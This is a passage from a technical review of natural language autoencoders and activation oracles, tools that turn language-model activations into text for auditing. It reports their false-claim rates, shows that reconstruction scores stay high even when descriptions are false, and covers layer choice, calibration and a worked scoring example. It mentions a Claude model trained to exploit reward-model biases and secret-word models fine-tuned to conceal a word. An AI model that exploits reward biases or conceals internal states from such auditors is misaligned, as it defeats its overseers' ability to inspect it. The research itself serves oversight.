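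| Number about to be written (Qwen3 32B) | None | Activation oracle | The same few numbers for different problems | No successful reading to explain |
| Invented people's attributes (Llama 3.1 8B) | Fine-tuning on the facts; no intervention | Patchscopes, LatentQA explainer | 0% | Yes |
| Secret word (Gemma 2 9B) | Fine-tuning to hint at the word; no intervention | Activation oracle | 21% | Yes |

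The invented attributes and secret words are stored facts, not reasoning steps. "Rabbit" and 491 are closer to reasoning, but the verbalizer could have inferred both.

### How often an NLA's claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and compared them with the text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. An auditor can expect an NLA to get the subject of a passage right more often than not, but most of the names and quotations wrong.

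Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, an NLA explanation included the claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the judge did not find there. But that is the Korean name for the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, and a sample passage elsewhere in the same work breaks off partway through that English title. If the researchers used the same passage here, the judge counted a translation as an error.

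A false claim about the text can also correctly reflect what the model computed, as the misplaced "rabbit" may have done. If an NLA wrote "the text mentions Texas" about the Dallas prompt, the judge would mark the claim as false even if "Texas" came from an intermediate result that the model had computed.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the explanations for the earlier tokens repeated each claim made about the final token. Claims that recurred were more often true, so checking for repetition helps filter out random inventions. It does not filter out inferences from the text, because a verbalizer can repeat those at neighboring tokens.

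Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that these results cover claims about the input text, not about the model's cognition. The rate for claims such as "the model has worked out that the state is Texas" could be higher or lower than 28%, and no one can measure it without knowing what the model has worked out.

Training can reduce the errors that a judge can check. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and added a short final phase in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The judge's instructions were to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so any effect on those claims would be indirect.

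### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

An NLA is trained to make activations recoverable from its explanations, but a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B gives a strong reason to doubt that a good reconstruction shows the explanation is true. Researchers trained two NLAs with Anthropic's released code and changed only the descriptions used for the warm start. For the control, Claude described what a model might be thinking about at the end of each passage, as usual. For the other NLA, Claude had to write false statements related to the passage.

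After the warm start, the control explained 0.61 of the variance in the activations and the falsely initialized NLA only 0.33. Reinforcement learning raised these to 0.70 and 0.68, but it hardly made the falsely initialized NLA's claims more accurate. On 1,000 new passages, a judge rated only 0.7% of them as plausible, meaning true of the text. The control's rate fell from 21% to 7.6% during the same training.

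Training did remove some content that was useless for reconstruction. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The sentence disappeared from the NLA's explanations in fewer than 100 training steps. A fixed sentence takes up space and carries no information about the particular activation, so the NLA benefits from dropping it. But a false statement that varies with the passage can still help the reconstructor.

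The researchers suggest two ways this could work. First, a few true statements may carry most of the information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph, which describes that word, explained 0.67 of the variance. Second, the falsehoods may relate to the passages in regular ways that the reconstructor learns to decode. In either case, a reconstruction score of 0.68 is compatible with almost every claim being false.

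The experiment was limited to one fairly old 7B model and 20,000 documents, while the released recipe uses 100,000. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are far more accurate than even the control's, so one shouldn't expect 92% of them to be false too. But it explains only about 0.61 of the variance, less than either small NLA. This comparison between models is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that better reconstruction means more truthful explanations.

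Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Denamganaï (2026) tested this on one released NLA in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the NLA's own reconstructor to compare explanations. The reconstructor ranked the right explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

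These false claims were about the conversation, so the test did not directly cover computed states. But if the result also holds for them, a reconstructor could give clearly different scores to an explanation of the Dallas prompt and an explanation of a recipe, yet almost the same score to "the state is Texas" and "the state is California".

An audit of individual claims points the same way. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim *c* at a time, and measured how much the reconstruction suffered:

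$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z$ is the original explanation, $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with that claim changed, and $\tilde r$ is a similarity score on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The original explanations scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims, and by more than 0.02 for 4.2%. These percentages are lower bounds because the test has low sensitivity. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction while masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the general subject rather than the specific facts.

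Somewhat more encouragingly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from explanations harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

Reconstruction doesn't rule out text inversion either. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last twelve tokens of the text instead of an explanation, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. An NLA could therefore score fairly high just by quoting the end of the prompt.

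### States that an explainer misses

An explainer can also omit a state that the model has computed. The most avoidable cause is reading the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score its answers during training. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned reward models and their biases. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models, although they often named particular biases, such as a preference for adding chocolate to recipes.

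The later NLAs may have been correct to omit reward-model bias, because the concept may be absent from the layers they read. Lindsey and colleagues had found features for it near the midpoint and not in later layers. An auditor with only a later NLA would still have missed it.

The best depth to read activations from varies between models and can vary within one model. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the target model's secret word in 6% of cases from activations halfway through the model and in 41% from activations three-quarters of the way through. For Gemma 2 9B, the best of the three depths tested was a quarter of the way through. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA was trained on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six of the secret words it did better on activations from an early layer.

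They therefore trained an NLA that receives layers 8 through 35 at once. It was better at reporting those six words and concepts that the researchers had injected at layer 12. This is a clear improvement for audits, but it has a drawback for studying when a model computes a bridge entity, because the explanation no longer shows which layer the entity came from.

Token position also affects how easily a state can be found. In the secret-word models, explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than elsewhere, so averaging activations over more tokens made the word harder to find. But when Qwen made up a fact, the signs were spread over the whole invented passage, and averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. A bridge entity that is readable mainly at the end of one phrase would probably behave more like the secret word. Auditors can't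 always solve this by reading every token, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider reading every token impractical for transcripts longer than around ten thousand tokens.

More training may also make an NLA omit useful information. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 4,913 math problems and told it to answer immediately, so any intermediate steps had to happen inside the model. They applied the NLA just before the answer and counted a problem as a success if any of five explanations mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas (which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots). The success rate rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that such information may not help reconstruction enough, so the NLA replaces it.

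This is one of the few tests of NLAs on unwritten reasoning steps, but its standard is low. The judge assessed whether a technique was plausible for the problem and the answer, without evidence that Qwen had used it. A verbalizer that recovered the problem could often guess a suitable technique. The later decline could therefore mean that the NLA reports fewer computed steps, or that it makes fewer such guesses.

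An explainer can also omit a concept that is present at the layer and position it reads. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, some oracles failed to name secret words that a simple classifier could still find.

### Improved oracles and measures of confidence

Bauer and colleagues improved activation oracles in June 2026 by changing the training questions, using text written by the target model, reading five neighboring layers and injecting the activations more strongly. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions produced the largest single gain, raising the average to 0.310. A separate score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

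The improved oracle's score of 84.6% is an average over four tests, including the number-prediction test, which rewards text recovery. It doesn't mean that 84.6% of the oracle's statements are true. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial, and they warn that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (May 2026) compared ways to estimate which of an oracle's answers to trust. It tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B answered "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong.

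Agreement between repeated answers worked much better. The researchers sampled 20 answers $a_1, \ldots, a_{20}$ to the same question and used the share that matched the most common one:

$$c = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\big[a_i = \text{mode}(a_1,\ldots,a_{20})\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for an answer that matches and 0 otherwise. This score was higher for the correct answer than for the incorrect one in 72% to 89% of pairs, depending on the oracle. For the written number, the range was 40% to 53%, where 50% is chance. Agreement is also fairly well calibrated, so answers that score 0.8 are right roughly 80% of the time, although the calibration depends on how much randomness the sampling allows.

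The best method was a forced choice, in which the researchers listed all 20 possible words and compared the probabilities the oracle gave them. This raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. It also distinguished right answers from wrong ones in 92–96% of pairs containing one of each. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", and in a third to a half of those cases the forced choice found the right word. A missing name in free text is therefore weak evidence that the oracle extracted nothing.

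None of these confidence scores shows where an answer came from. This hardly matters with secret words, because the text doesn't contain the word and an oracle without activations could be right at most one time in twenty. With the Dallas prompt, an oracle that guessed from the text would answer "Texas" all 20 times and get the highest possible confidence. Calibration on secret words therefore may not hold for bridge entities.

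### A worked example of scoring

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, researchers test an explainer on 200 two-hop prompts. The explainer names the bridge entity on 120 prompts, and a text-only baseline, which is given the prompt but no activations, names it on 90.

On its own, the 60% success rate is weak evidence that the explainer reads activations, because the baseline reaches 45% without them. The difference of 30 prompts is evidence that the explainer has some advantage over the baseline, but that advantage might come from better knowledge of films and cities, or from practice at answering this kind of question. The number of states the explainer read could also be higher or lower than 30. It might have read the entity from the activation on many prompts where the baseline could guess it, or it might not have read any.

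The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer three attributes, such as a writer's native language, either from a text or from NLA explanations of its own activations on that text. Qwen3-8B did better with the explanations than with the text under almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with the explanations. For the two-hop test, the fairest baseline would be a text-trained control like the one Bauer and colleagues tried for their oracles.

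The researchers then swap the bridge entity inside the target model, as with Texas and California, without changing the prompt. The explainer now names the new entity on 50 of the 200 prompts, the old one on 60 and neither on 90.

The 50 are the best evidence that the explainer reads the state, because the prompt still points to the old entity. Some could be coincidences, so the researchers should also count how often the explainer names the same replacement entities when there is no swap, and subtract:

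$$\text{response rate} = \frac{n_{\text{new}}^{\text{swap}} - n_{\text{new}}^{\text{no swap}}}{N}$$

If the explainer named them on 4 prompts without a swap, the response rate would be (50 − 4)/200, or 23%. That is much lower than the original 60% and closer to what an auditor wants to know.

The explainer may still name the old entity on 60 prompts because it recovers the prompt and reasons from it, or because the swap was incomplete and left some trace of Texas in the activation. On the 90 prompts where it names neither entity, it may have failed to read the new state, or the intervention may have damaged the activation too much for the explainer to describe. To check for damage, the researchers could add a random vector of the same size and count how often the explainer still names the old entity. If that number also falls from 120 to about 60, the fall after the swap is not specific evidence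 about the bridge entity.

For explainers that rank candidates, Gong and colleagues propose keeping the list of candidates fixed during a swap. A change in the ranking must then come from the activation, because the text can't add or remove candidates.

Before scoring any of these explanations, the researchers need to show that the swap changes the target model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", as predicted. If the model still answers "Austin", it may have used a memorised shortcut, or the swap may have missed the representation that the model uses. In that case, an explainer that reported Texas might be right, while one that reported California would be describing the inserted vector, with no evidence that the model used it.

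The researchers should therefore select the valid prompts from the target model's answers alone, before they look at the explanations. Suppose the answer changes as predicted on 125 of the 200 prompts, including 45 of the 50 on which the explainer named the new entity. The rate on valid prompts would be 45/125, or 36%, before subtracting coincidences. On the other 75 prompts, the researchers don't know which entity the model used, so they can't mark either name as right or wrong.
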